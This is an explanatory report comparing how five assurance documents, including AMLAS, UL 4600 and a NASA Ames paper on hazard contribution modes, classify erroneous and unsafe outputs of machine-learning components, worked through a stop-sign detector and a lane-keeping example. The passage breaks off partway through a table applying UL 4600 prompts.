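# How five assurance documents classify erroneous and unsafe machine-learning outputs

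## Output errors, hazards and the five documents

Machine learning (ML) is a way of building software that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Engineers use it in cars, aircraft and medical equipment, where a bad output can injure people. To argue that such a system is safe, an engineer has to explain how the outputs of its ML component can contribute to harm. "ML component" here means the part of the system whose behaviour comes from data, together with the software and hardware that run it.

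Five documents classify erroneous and unsafe machine-learning outputs: the AMLAS method from the University of York, the product standard UL 4600, the road-vehicle specification ISO/PAS 8800, the machine-learning guidance of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), and a research paper with two authors from NASA's Ames Research Center. They use different categories, and for the most part they sort by different properties. Comparing them requires some vocabulary from safety engineering and one example simple enough to apply to all five.

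### How an output reaches the road

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that reads traffic signs. A camera produces a stream of still images, or frames. A pre-processing step evens out the light, removes noise and resizes each frame. The object detector, which is the ML component, then draws a box around each object it finds and labels the contents, for example as "stop sign". The boxes and labels go to an object database, which combines them with information from other sensors, tracks objects from frame to frame and estimates where they are and where they are heading. A decision component reads the database and chooses an action, which the brakes, accelerator or steering then carry out.

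A stop sign appears in many frames as the car approaches, so the decision component has many chances to receive a detection, and missing the sign in one frame may have no effect. A seemingly modest error can also become more serious as it passes through the system. Paterson and colleagues describe a motorway sign that applies only to vehicles taking the exit. A car that misjudges the sign's location may stop abruptly on the main carriageway.

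The requirements engineers set for the component should therefore depend on the rest of the system. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), allows lighter requirements where a conventional backup does the same job. It also asks engineers to treat the human supervisor as part of the system and to account for that person's tendency to trust the machine too readily. Real vehicles have more ML components than the example. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the US National Academies, describes a typical design with eight computer-vision components, which feed further modules that may also be built with ML.

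### Fault, error and failure

Dependability engineering, the study of how far people can justifiably rely on a computing system, has standard terms for things going wrong. They usually come from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues. A system delivers a service to a user, who may be a person or another system. A *failure* is an event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the known or supposed cause of an error, and it can lie dormant for a long time before producing one.

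A defective memory cell in the detector's computer is a fault, which stays dormant until the detector reads that cell. The wrong number that then enters the calculation is an error. If the detector outputs a wrong label as a result, it has failed. But each component is itself a system inside a larger one, so for the car as a whole the wrong label is still only an internal error. If the database holds twenty correct detections of the same sign, the car may still stop where it should. Avižienis and colleagues emphasize that many errors never reach the outside of the system.

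ML engineers use "error" differently, to mean the difference between an output and a reference value for that input. *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) notes the mismatch with the dependability sense, in which the reference is what the system is required to do. The ML reference value need not be a requirement. If a detector places a sign 0.4 m from its true position, it has an ML error of 0.4 m, but it has not failed if the requirement tolerates more than that.

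This report uses *output error* for a difference between an output and a named reference, and *failure* for an output or behaviour that does not meet a stated requirement. Dependability engineering defines failure more broadly. Avižienis and colleagues also include cases where the system meets its specification but the specification described the job badly. Such cases are common enough with ML components, and the five documents treat them differently enough, that they need their own term, defined below.

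### Ground truth, hazards and the operating domain

Output errors are usually judged against the *ground truth*, the value that people take as correct for a given input. The ground truth is usually a human label or a measurement, and it can be wrong. Annotators omit bounding boxes, draw them badly or pick the wrong label. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of retinal images in which the same ML model showed 30% fewer errors when its labels came from three specialists who discussed each case until they agreed, rather than from a majority vote of the same three. If a requirement allows 50 cm between a pedestrian's reported and true position, somebody also has to decide which point on the pedestrian to use. Hawkins and colleagues suggest the extremity nearest the roadway.

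A *false negative* is a failure to report something that is there, and a *false positive* is a report of something that is not. Both are dangerous for stop signs. A car that misses a sign may enter a junction at speed, while one that detects a nonexistent sign may brake for no reason, and the driver behind may run into it or swerve out to overtake. Hawkins and colleagues use speed signs to show that the number of errors is a poor measure of safety. Reading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph and reading it as 70 mph each count as one misclassification, though the risks differ.

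A *hazard* is a state of the whole system that can lead to harm, such as a car approaching a junction too fast to stop at the line. A detector's output can contribute to a hazard but is never one by itself. An output that contributes to a hazard in the situation at hand is *contextually unsafe*, whether or not it is accurate.

A system may be inside or outside its *operating domain*, the set of conditions under which it is designed to work, often called the operational design domain or ODD. Paterson and colleagues describe the sign detector's domain by rain, fog, glare, ambient light, and how much the sign is hidden or damaged. Checking whether a system is inside its domain can be difficult. The National Academies give the example of a car designed for motorways in daylight and good weather. The car could check its position by satellite and look for fog with its cameras, but if that check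 relies on ML, it will make mistakes too.

### Why ML outputs resist ordinary specification

Testers can check conventional software against a written specification. The National Academies argue that a learned component's specification is its training examples. This specification always has gaps, because nobody can collect every image a camera might produce. Safety therefore depends on an assumption of smoothness, which means that the component will treat an image between two training images roughly as it treats those two. There is also no clear way to write the missing rule, because it would have to define in terms of pixels what it means for an image to contain a car. Smith and colleagues cite Salay and Czarnecki's point that if someone could write the specification, there might be no reason to use ML.

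Learned components also make mistakes at a rate that is high by the standards of conventional engineering. Some mistakes come from the input, since a distant sign in fog may be ambiguous to anyone. The rest come from training, which tends to favor accuracy on common cases over accuracy on rare ones and may lead a model to rely on a coincidental pattern in its data. The National Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background. They also print photographs of stop signs in ordinary and harsh conditions, and expect a detector trained only on the ordinary ones to have difficulty with the others.

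Roads are what the National Academies call an open world, meaning that new kinds of object appear even inside the operating domain. Designers can add a second component to flag unfamiliar inputs, but a network tends to learn only the features it needs to tell its known classes apart. It will therefore treat a new object that differs only in some other feature as familiar.

Formal proof covers only narrow classes of disturbance, so engineers fall back on testing, which yields estimated error rates. The National Academies conclude that perception built with ML will never be perfect and that today's components fall short of safety-critical standards. If that is right, engineers have to assume that output errors will occur and explain which ones matter and what the rest of the system does when they happen. To do that, they need categories of error.

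### Safety cases and how to draw them

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Many engineers draw it in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) maintains the reference text for GSN, the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021).

A GSN diagram starts from a *goal*, which is a claim. In the sign-detector example of Paterson and colleagues, the top goal is that the object detection component satisfies the safety requirements allocated to it in the defined environment. *Context* boxes beside the goal point to the requirements and to descriptions of the environment, the vehicle and the component. An *assumption* is a statement taken for granted, here that the vehicle's safety engineers identified the right requirements. A *strategy* below the goal states how the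 argument is divided. Paterson and colleagues divide theirs into development and deployment, each with its own goals. Goals are divided further until each is small enough to be supported directly by a *solution*, GSN's term for a piece of evidence such as a test report. Arrows with solid heads mean "is supported by", and arrows with hollow heads mean "in context of".

Engineers reuse argument structures as *patterns*, with blanks for the details of each system. A case built from a pattern uses the pattern's categories. If the pattern's goals cover only missed signs and false signs, the finished case will have no goal about signs in the wrong place and require no evidence about them, though its diagram will look complete.

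### Five kinds of text

*Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, from the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, describes a six-stage process for developers and safety engineers to produce a safety case for an ML component. Hawkins and colleagues offer it as guidance only and warn against using it without other standards, because it takes the system's safety requirements as given.

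UL 4600 is a standard for a whole product. The current third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), covers the safety argument for vehicles that drive themselves without human supervision. UL Standards & Engagement (2023) announced in *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* that this edition added self-driving trucks to the standard's scope. The first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), already required a safety case built from claims and included long lists of prompts to remind the safety case's writers what to consider.

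ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is an industry specification. "PAS" stands for Publicly Available Specification, which ISO can issue sooner than a full International Standard. ISO/PAS 8800 extends two older standards to artificial intelligence. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, and ISO 21448 deals with functional insufficiencies, which are shortcomings of specification or performance that can cause harm even when nothing has broken. ISO/PAS 8800 leaves hazard analysis to those vehicle-level standards. ISO is preparing a replacement and on 7 October 2026 registered *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, on definitions and concepts, and *Part 2*, on general requirements.

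EASA is a regulator, but its texts are not yet law. In a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists Issue 2 of its AI Concept Paper, from March 2024; a Proposed Issue 03, from June 2026, on which it took comments until 12 August; and a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07. According to the notice's full title, which the Czech Civil Aviation Authority reproduces in *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), it contains detailed specifications with acceptable means of compliance and guidance material. Of the five documents, the notice comes closest to binding rules. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second notice would follow in 2026 to add the general framework to the regulations for each branch of aviation.

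Smith and colleagues' paper is research, not NASA policy. They present their categories as a guide to systematic thinking and say they did not try to make the list complete.

| Document | Issuer and edition | Sector | Legal standing | Level at which it works | What its categories are for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMLAS | Centre for Assuring Autonomy, University of York; Version 1, February 2021 | Any, including healthcare, cars and aerospace | None; guidance | ML component | Setting requirements that the outputs must meet |
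| UL 4600 | UL Standards & Engagement; third edition, March 2023 | Autonomous vehicles and other unsupervised products | Voluntary standard | Whole product | Reminding the writers of a safety case what to consider |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | ISO; first edition, December 2024; successor in preparation | Series-production road vehicles, except mopeds | Voluntary specification | AI system, in view of its effect on the vehicle | Tracing errors to causes and grading their effect on safety |
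| EASA guidance | EASA; Concept Paper Issue 2, March 2024, and Proposed Issue 03, June 2026; NPA 2025-07, November 2025 | Civil aviation | Guidance and draft specifications | AI-based system, within the safety assessment of the aircraft or service | Relating outputs to failure conditions and to the operating domain |
| Hazard contribution modes | Smith and colleagues; 2020 | Any | None; research | ML output, in relation to a system hazard | Finding outputs that can do harm, accurate ones included |

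The five documents are different kinds of text, and their categories serve different purposes, so a missing category is often not a defect. AMLAS, for example, has no scheme for grading vehicle-level hazards because its users are supposed to have graded them already. Ranking the five by how many kinds of error each one names would be a mistake.

### The eight outputs

Comparing the documents on the same eight outputs shows how they differ. The detector is the stop-sign detector of Paterson and colleagues, with their limit of 1.2 m between a sign's reported and true positions. The outputs were invented for this comparison and do not indicate how often such outputs occur.

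1. The detector misses a stop sign in one frame and finds it in the next.
2. It misses a stop sign in every frame because of fog, and the operating domain allows for fog of that density.
3. It reports a tree as a stop sign.
4. It finds a stop sign but places it 1.5 m from its true position, 0.3 m beyond the limit.
5. A lorry passes with a real stop sign on its load. The detector labels and locates the sign correctly, and the car brakes for it.
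6. The car meets a foreign sign from outside the operating domain, and the detector gives it a wrong label with high confidence.
7. The detector labels and locates a stop sign correctly, but the result arrives too late for the car to stop.
8. A hardware fault flips one bit in memory, a 0 to a 1 or the reverse, and the detector puts a wrong label on a sign that it would otherwise have read correctly.

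Outputs 5 and 7 match the ground truth for the image but still put the car in danger. Output 1 is clearly wrong, though it may well be harmless. Testing the trained model alone would not reveal the problem with output 7, because lateness depends on the hardware that runs the model. Hawkins and colleagues note that engineers can check real-time requirements only on the integrated component.

The description goes no further than "quite possibly". Whether one missed frame matters depends on the frame rate, the car's speed and the number of detections the decision component needs before it acts. The list does not specify any of these, and some of the classifications below depend on such facts.

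## Test each output for accuracy, conformity and safety (NASA Ames)

Smith and colleagues compare each output with three references: the best possible output, the requirement, and a safety threshold. An engineer who compares outputs only with the ground truth will flag some that do not matter and overlook some that do. The scheme is mostly useful for finding outputs that pass one comparison and fail another.

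### Three references

The reference for judging accuracy is the best possible output, which is the ground truth where one exists. Some components have no ground truth. In reinforcement learning, for example, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, and nobody labels the right action in advance. Smith and colleagues then use the optimal value, the output that scores best on the function that training optimizes. Engineers set a bound around the reference, and any output inside the bound counts as accurate. This accuracy describes a single output, whereas the "accuracy" that ML engineers usually report is the share of correct outputs over a set of inputs.

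The requirement is normally looser than the accuracy bound. An output outside the bound that still meets the requirement is inaccurate but "operationally acceptable", and one that breaks the requirement has failed. Smith and colleagues group both under the heading "with error".

The safety threshold is the limit beyond which an output can move the system into a hazardous state. Engineers have to derive it from the system as a whole. For example, they might work out how close a car may come to the edge of its lane, then allot part of that margin to the component that measures the car's position. Smith and colleagues do not explain how to divide the margin, and they leave methods for finding thresholds outside the paper's scope. For illustration, they treat the system's threshold and the component's as the same. They also concede that a simple range of acceptable error may not be enough, particularly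 for components that sort inputs into classes. The stop-sign detector's errors cannot be measured as distances, so a threshold for missed signs would have to take another form, perhaps a number of missed frames in a row.

The direction of an error can matter as much as its size. In the diagram that Smith and colleagues use to explain the scheme, one inaccurate output is safe while an accurate one is unsafe. The inaccurate output has the larger error, so size alone can't determine safety. For a car near a kerb, for example, overestimating the distance is dangerous, but underestimating it may not be.

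### Four hazard contribution modes

A hazard contribution mode is a way an output can lead to a hazardous state of the system. An output on the safe side of the threshold therefore has no mode, even if it fails its requirement. This is the main difference from failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), an established method in which engineers list the ways a part can fail and trace the effects up through the system. FMEA includes harmless failures and leaves out dangerous outputs that are not failures. Smith and colleagues expect engineers to use the two methods together.

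The NASA Ames document sorts hazardous outputs into four modes by whether they are accurate and whether they are expected. Performance is *expected* if, for inputs that the system requirements cover, the component does at least as well in operation as it did in validation. *Unexpected* performance is an output or effect that nobody anticipated and that did not appear during validation, for instance because of an unforeseen interaction between two system functions.

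Their example of the *expected and accurate* mode is a lane-keeping function. An ML component finds lane markings in the camera image and estimates the car's distance from them. Its training data did not account for markings that road workers had removed. On a road where removed markings are still visible, the component locates them correctly and measures the distance accurately. The car then steers by lines that no longer apply and may drift into the next lane. Smith and colleagues say this mode arises when safety analysts have identified conditions that lead to a hazard, but developers leave those conditions out of the training data, the tests or the optimization.

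The *expected with error* example uses the same function on an ordinary road. The sensors, their placement, image preprocessing and the merging of sensor data each add some error. If the developers never checked the total error against the safety threshold, the component may overestimate the distance to the lane boundary, and a steering correction may then take the car out of its lane.

Smith and colleagues illustrate the *unexpected and accurate* mode with an unmanned aircraft that has learned to avoid collisions by reinforcement learning. Banking left earned rewards in training because it avoids a collision in some situations. In operation, another aircraft appears head-on at short range, and the rules of the air require both aircraft to bank right. If the ML component banks left and the human pilot in the other aircraft follows the rules, the two aircraft turn into the same airspace.

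The example of *unexpected with error* is a car's pedestrian detector that performed well on average in validation. At night or in poor visibility, it misses a pedestrian in dark clothing against a dark background, and the car does not brake.

Whether the output in each example counts as "accurate" depends on the choice of reference. The component that follows removed markings gives an accurate distance to a painted line but an inaccurate distance to the edge of the lane. Banking left is optimal only because the reward function leaves out the rules of the air. An engineer could therefore call either output an error by choosing a better reference. Smith and colleagues' description is still worth keeping because it matches what developers will see. The component will score well on every test, since the tests use the same incomplete reference as the training.

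The examples give less support for the distinction between expected and unexpected outputs. Removed markings and dark-clad pedestrians are both conditions that the developers failed to cover properly. They differ in that the safety analysts are supposed to have known about the markings. If nobody at the company had thought of removed markings, the same output from the same component would be unexpected.

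### The same error in two lanes

Suppose an ML component estimates how far a car is from the centre of its lane. The accuracy bound is 0.10 m and the requirement is 0.25 m. The safety threshold is 0.40 m in a normal lane but only 0.08 m in a lane narrowed by roadworks, because the car has less room on either side. The numbers are invented, and the limits apply equally to the left and right.

| Error | Against the accuracy bound and requirement | Normal lane (threshold 0.40 m) | Narrowed lane (threshold 0.08 m) |
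|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 m | Accurate | Safe, no mode | Safe, no mode |
| 0.09 m | Accurate | Safe, no mode | Unsafe: expected and accurate |
| 0.20 m | Inaccurate, meets the requirement | Safe, no mode | Unsafe: expected with error |
| 0.30 m | Failed | Safe, no mode | Unsafe: expected with error |
| 0.45 m | Failed | Unsafe: expected with error | Unsafe: expected with error |

The table assumes that the system requirements cover narrowed lanes and that the component performs as it did in validation. If nobody had anticipated narrowed lanes, the measurements would be the same, but the output there with a 0.09 m error would be classified as unexpected and accurate, and the three with larger errors as unexpected with error.

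An error of 0.09 m is harmless in the normal lane but hazardous in the narrowed one. The 0.30 m error in the normal lane is a failure that creates no hazard, so an FMEA would include it but an analysis by modes would not. The 0.09 m and 0.20 m errors in the narrowed lane are the most worrying because both would pass a test against the requirement.

The engineer could tighten the requirement to 0.08 m for narrowed lanes, but would then have to tighten the accuracy bound as well. Otherwise the 0.09 m error would be a failure inside the accuracy bound, and the scheme has no category for that because Smith and colleagues treat failed outputs as a subdivision of those with error. With both tightened, no accurate output in this example is hazardous. So where the output is a number, an accurate but hazardous output may only mean that the requirement is too loose for the situation. Tightening a tolerance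 would not help with the removed markings or the banking aircraft, because in those cases the component is measuring or optimizing the wrong thing.

### An argument pattern for accurate outputs

Smith and colleagues use patterns in Goal Structuring Notation to bring the analysis into the safety case. They print one in full, for the expected and accurate mode. Its top goal is that the mode is acceptably managed for a named component. A context box names the hazardous state, and the engineer fills in the pattern once for each hazard the component could contribute to.

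Below the top goal, the argument has two branches. In the first, the engineer shows for each of the component's outputs either that it is not hazardous when accurate or that the system masks its value when it crosses the safety threshold. The masking option assumes that the system can detect the crossing. The second branch covers the causes of the mode and requires evidence that the developers have dealt with each. Such evidence could show that the training and validation data include the known conditions that lead to the hazard, that the training process penalizes those conditions, and that the tests cover them. Smith and colleagues suggest adding the penalty as an extra term in the loss function, the measure of error that training reduces, and then checking with robustness tests that the change has worked.

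In the lane example, the branch about outputs is easy to complete for the normal lane, because an accurate estimate is never more than 0.10 m off and the threshold is 0.40 m. In the narrowed lane, estimates that are off by between 0.08 m and 0.10 m are accurate but hazardous, so the system has to mask them. The assumption about detection is doubtful here, because nothing in the car measures the component's error directly. To tell an error of 0.09 m from one of 0.07 m, the car would need a second measurement good to about a centimetre, which would make the first largely unnecessary.

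The car might plausibly detect the narrowed lane and respond by slowing down or handing control to the driver. That seems a reasonable design, but it would mean setting aside every estimate in narrowed lanes, including the good ones, and the engineer would need evidence that the car recognizes such lanes reliably. The pattern does not require this evidence because it includes detection as an assumption. An engineer who uses the pattern would do better to turn that assumption into a goal.

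### Prevention and runtime detection

Smith and colleagues mainly recommend prevention for the expected modes. If analysts already know that a condition leads to a hazard, developers can include it in the training data, penalize it in the loss function and test for it. For outputs with error, developers also need to derive valid safety thresholds for the component from the system's thresholds, and to run tests that measure errors against the component's thresholds.

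Developers cannot do this for a condition nobody has thought of, so for the unexpected modes Smith and colleagues rely more on catching a bad output after it has occurred. A runtime monitor can check outputs against safety bounds. A fail-safe mechanism can disconnect the component when confidence in it falls too low, which requires quantifying that confidence. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) develops such a measure for whole systems, extending earlier work on single components. Engineers can also build the same function in two different ways and have a monitor look for disagreement.

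The division is one of emphasis, because preventive measures can also reduce the unexpected modes. Smith and colleagues suggest two causes particular to these modes: insufficient validation and *dataset shift*, a statistical difference between training data and operational data. Developers can reduce both in advance by describing the operating environment more fully, collecting better data and validating more thoroughly. Some of the other preventive measures should help too, because the expected and unexpected modes share many causes.

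Runtime detection is less convincing for outputs that are unexpected and accurate. Banking left is an ordinary manoeuvre, within any limit on what the aircraft may do. A monitor would catch it in the head-on encounter only if someone had programmed in the rule about banking right, and a team that thought of doing this would presumably have trained the component on the rule too. A second, independently built component would help only if its developers had not also left out the rule.

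Pai later co-wrote *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) with engineers from Thales, Airbus and Rockdale Systems. The paper makes the problem clearer by defining *novelty* data as inputs that appear to lie inside the operating domain but would lie outside it if its designers had described it with one more parameter. In its example, the designers specify a takeoff function's domain by altitude and airspeed alone. In warmer air than they assumed, the component receives an airspeed that looks ordinary but is invalid in context, and it gives a response suited to other conditions. Kaakai and colleagues point out that monitoring may be unable to detect such inputs. If it could, the designers would already have included the missing parameter. A monitor may still catch the effects if the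 response goes out of range. When the response looks normal, the main defence Kaakai and colleagues offer is prevention, through a more careful search for parameters during development. Smith and colleagues would presumably call this case unexpected.

### Weak points and concessions

Smith and colleagues see "conceptually little difference" between the hazards that expected and unexpected modes can cause. A car that leaves its lane is in the same danger whether or not anyone foresaw it. The distinction describes what the engineers know and helps them choose a remedy, but a safety argument may not need it.

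The distinction between expected and unexpected modes is also awkward to apply before a system enters service. An analyst who writes down a specific hazardous output has already anticipated it. The unexpected modes can then contain only general entries, such as "some unforeseen input", and outputs from past incidents, which ought to move to the expected modes as soon as the team learns of them. The unexpected modes still remind the team to pay for monitors and fallbacks even when the list of known hazards looks complete, but they do not help anyone find a particular bad output.

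The rule for combining the modes is a more serious weakness. An overarching pattern combines the four mode-specific arguments to support the claim that the component's overall contribution to the relevant hazards is acceptably managed, on the grounds that each mode is under control. Smith and colleagues concede that this provides only part of the assurance, because a component's contribution often depends on other components and how they interact. They leave that analysis outside the paper's scope.

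In the lane example, the 0.08 m threshold is the component's share of a margin, and it holds only while the rest of the car stays within its own share. Suppose the path-planning software moves the car 0.1 m sideways to give a lorry more room, and nobody allowed for this when dividing up the margin. An output with a 0.07 m error in the same direction is accurate and its error is below the threshold, so it has no mode, yet the car may now cross the line. All four arguments could be sound and the car could still leave its lane. An engineer who uses the pattern therefore needs a separate argument that the shares together fit within the margin and remain valid when several components act at once.

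The scheme also omits timing. Its three references concern the value of an output, and Smith and colleagues give no mode for a correct value that arrives late. An engineer could write a deadline into the requirement, but the scheme doesn't prompt anyone to do so. Other methods do prompt analysts to consider timing. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson, Pai and colleagues, 2023) examines how adding ML to common aviation architectures affects their safety. Slides from a talk on that work mention SHARD, which analysts use to search for undesired behaviour with the guide words omission, commission, early, late and value.

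Smith and colleagues say that nobody can generalize about the effects of a mode without details of the component, the system and the operating context, and that some mitigations have problems of their own. For example, more varied training data can stop training from settling on a solution, and formal analysis of robustness may be of little use against risks with very small probabilities. They hypothesize that the modes apply to every kind of learning, and support this with illustrative examples. They did not try the scheme on a real component, so there is no evidence yet that it helps engineers find hazards they would otherwise have missed.

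### Later work at Ames

The modes have had little visible influence. A bibliographic record of the paper by Smith and colleagues shows two citations in Scopus, and several later publications from Ames do not use the scheme.

Kaakai and colleagues mention the modes only as one example of the effects engineers might look for. They classify inputs instead. Besides novelty data, their categories include nominal data from the interior of the operating domain, edge and corner cases at its limits, outliers beyond it, and *inliers*, points that a processing error has moved inside it. For each category, engineers ask what the component might do and how the surrounding system should respond. A practical advantage over starting from outputs is that developers can collect test data by category before they have a component to test.

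Denney and Pai later studied assurance during operation. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) describes a move from safety architectures and arguments towards safety performance indicators and updates to the assurance case. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) ties such indicators to the risk assessment behind a safety case, using an aircraft that taxis autonomously as the example. This approach may deal with unexpected outputs better than a category for them would, because analysts can revise the risk assessment when measurements in service show that a risk is higher than they thought.

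*Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), a NASA memorandum meant to inform the US aviation regulator, leaves the safety threshold out of its definition of a correct output. An output within the error bounds of the requirement is correct, and any other output has failed. By this test, an output with an error of 0.20 m in the narrowed lane is correct. The memorandum addresses safety by asking engineers to validate the requirements and to show separately that the component does not contribute to dangerous conditions of the aircraft. It also keeps the categories of input data and recommends runtime monitors. On this approach, the problem in the narrowed lane is a bad requirement. That is simpler than a scheme with four modes, and arguably a better diagnosis of the lane example. But someone still has to discover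 that the requirement is bad, and comparing outputs with a safety threshold is one way to do it.

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works in the opposite direction from the modes, from the danger down to the component. The example is a system that looks for no-entry signs while an aircraft taxis and warns the crew. The safety assessment allows the ML component to miss a sign with a probability of at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation. The detector examines 12 images, and the component confirms a sign if at least six of them contain a detection. It therefore misses the sign if the detector misses it in seven or more images. If each image has the same probability *p* of a miss, independently of the others, the probability of missing the sign is

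P(at least 7 misses) = Σ C(12, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(12 − *i*), summed from *i* = 7 to 12,

where C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of 12. The result reaches the limit at a *p* of about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which gives a probability of roughly 5 × 10⁻⁵.

This calculation shows how much a single missed frame matters, which the modes leave to judgement. In Pai's system, up to six misses out of 12 are harmless. The calculation assumes that the images are independent, but successive images of the same sign are not, as Pai acknowledges. In the extreme case where glare hides the sign in either all 12 images or none, a detector that misses 10% of images also misses 10% of signs, which is 500 times the limit. Pai uses the assumption only to set the requirements and says that engineers must verify them on realistic, correlated images. Those tests have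 to include the requirement on whole sequences, because this detector would meet the requirement on single images.

Pai's derivation covers only missed signs. It assumes that the scene contains nothing else that could be mistaken for a no-entry sign, and Pai leaves false positives to future work. Pai counts every incorrect response as a failure and every correct one as a success. The calculation does not account for accurate detections that cause a hazard, which Smith and colleagues had made a separate category.

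## List the ways an output can be wrong (UL 4600)

Pai's calculation covers one kind of error, the missed sign. A detector can go wrong in many other ways, and engineers who overlook one will not set a limit on it or test for it. UL 4600 addresses this problem with long lists of prompts.

### Requirements and prompts

Each clause of UL 4600 contains a requirement followed by a list of "prompt elements". According to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, each prompt is graded mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, the standard's lead technical contributor, told the magazine that the document lists "all the 'Did you think of that?' things to consider". These include lightning striking a moving vehicle and black tyre treads on a freshly paved black road.

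UL 4600 does not prescribe a sensor, a design method or a pass mark. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), from the driverless-taxi company, describes it as explicitly non-prescriptive about design process and safety methodology. UL (2023) places the question of how much risk society should accept outside the standard's scope. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that a product is safe under UL 4600 if its remaining risk is acceptable as defined by its own safety case. Two companies could therefore both conform while accepting different amounts of risk.

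Developers have to consider every prompt and argue that the risk is acceptable, but the vehicle need not handle every situation on the list. They may exclude a condition from the operating domain if they argue that the exclusion does not itself create an unacceptable risk. In UL's example, the vehicle's domain excludes snow. Unforecast snow may still fall during a trip, so the developers have to show that the vehicle can stop in its lane in the snow. They also need evidence that snow is rare enough in that area for occasional stops in a traffic lane to be acceptable.

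Koopman designed UL 4600 to work alongside other standards. In *The UL 4600 Guidebook*, Koopman (2022) calls it an umbrella that keeps developers from missing things. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) still treats it as an umbrella over ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and other standards.

The current edition of UL 4600 is the third, dated 17 March 2023. The first appeared on 1 April 2020 and the second on 15 March 2022. The clause numbers below come from the first edition or its final draft. According to Koopman, the second edition kept the same structure, but UL revised the requirements for sensors and object tracking in Section 8, the section most relevant here. Anyone writing a safety case should check the numbers against the third edition, which UL lets people read online for free.

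### Perception and machine learning in Section 8

Section 8 covers the functions that let a vehicle drive itself. Haxthausen, Lecomte and Peleska applied it to a driverless train that exists only as a design in *Standardisation Considerations for Autonomous Train Control*. The train's perception components detect obstacles, classify trackside signals, recognize landmarks and check for passengers near the doors. Classifying signals is much like detecting stop signs.

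Under Clause 8.1, developers identify the hazards that come from autonomy, describe the consequences for the operating domain, and work out how each stage of the system, from the sensors to the brakes, contributes to the hazards. Clause 8.3 covers sensing, 8.4 perception, and 8.5 machine learning. A perception component that uses ML has to satisfy both 8.4 and 8.5.

Clause 8.4.1 requires developers to show that perception performs acceptably. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) reports that the evidence must include at least the rates of false negatives and false positives, and may include "other relevant metrics". The review used the final draft of December 2019, which UL (2019) approved for public release and which is almost identical to the first edition. Haxthausen and colleagues consider the two rates insufficient for obstacle detection,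 because a train also needs an accurate distance to the obstacle to choose between its normal and emergency brakes.

Clause 8.4 also requires an *ontology*, a list of the kinds of object and situation that the component has to tell apart. Testers check each result against it. If a child stands in the doorway and the component reports an adult, it fails the test. The obstacle detector's ontology has to distinguish the train's own track from neighbouring tracks. If the detector reports an object on a neighbouring track when there is none, it also fails, even though the train would correctly keep going. The NASA Ames scheme, by contrast, has no mode for a harmless error.

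The ontology cannot include everything, so developers also have to test how the component responds to things outside it. Haxthausen and colleagues give the example of furniture left on a platform. The component does not have to identify a sofa, but it must not malfunction when one is present.

Clause 8.5 adds requirements about learning. Under 8.5.3.2, developers have to justify their training data, which must cover the ontology without bias and account for rare events with severe consequences. Testers should also check that the component gives correct answers for the right reasons. A door monitor that recognizes a child only by the doll in the child's hand should fail this check, because it could miss a child who isn't holding one.

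Haxthausen and colleagues conclude that the error rate should be the same for every entry in the ontology. They argue that a door monitor with very good overall accuracy would be unacceptable if it regularly failed to recognize people in wheelchairs. The example is convincing, but equal error rates seem a doubtful goal in general. Missing a stop sign is usually more dangerous than missing a parking sign, so a detector for both should make fewer errors on stop signs.

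*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4* (2023), a study of driverless freight trains, found that developers could not certify a learned obstacle detector under the existing European railway standards alone. Under UL 4600, they can include the remaining systematic failures of imperfect machine learning in the failure model and calculate the resulting risk.

### The list applied to the stop-sign detector

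To use the lists, an engineer answers each prompt with either an error the detector could make or a reason the prompt does not apply. The table shows the answers for a shortened list of paraphrased prompts. Those marked 8.1 are questions an engineer would reach by working out how each stage contributes to the hazard of approaching a junction too fast to stop. The table omits the prompts' grades because Haxthausen and colleagues do not give them for the prompts they apply.

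| Prompt | Basis | Entry for the stop-sign detector | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed objects | 8.4.1 | Misses a sign in one frame or in all of them | 1, 2 |
| False detections | 8.4.1 | Reports a sign where there is none | 3 |
| Results that do not match the ontology | 8.4 | Gives a sign the wrong label, or treats a sign that does not apply to the car as one that does | 5, 6, 8 |
| Objects outside the ontology | 8.4 | Forces an unfamiliar sign into a known class | 6 |
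| Inaccurate position | 8.4 | Places a sign too near, too far or too much to one side | 4 |
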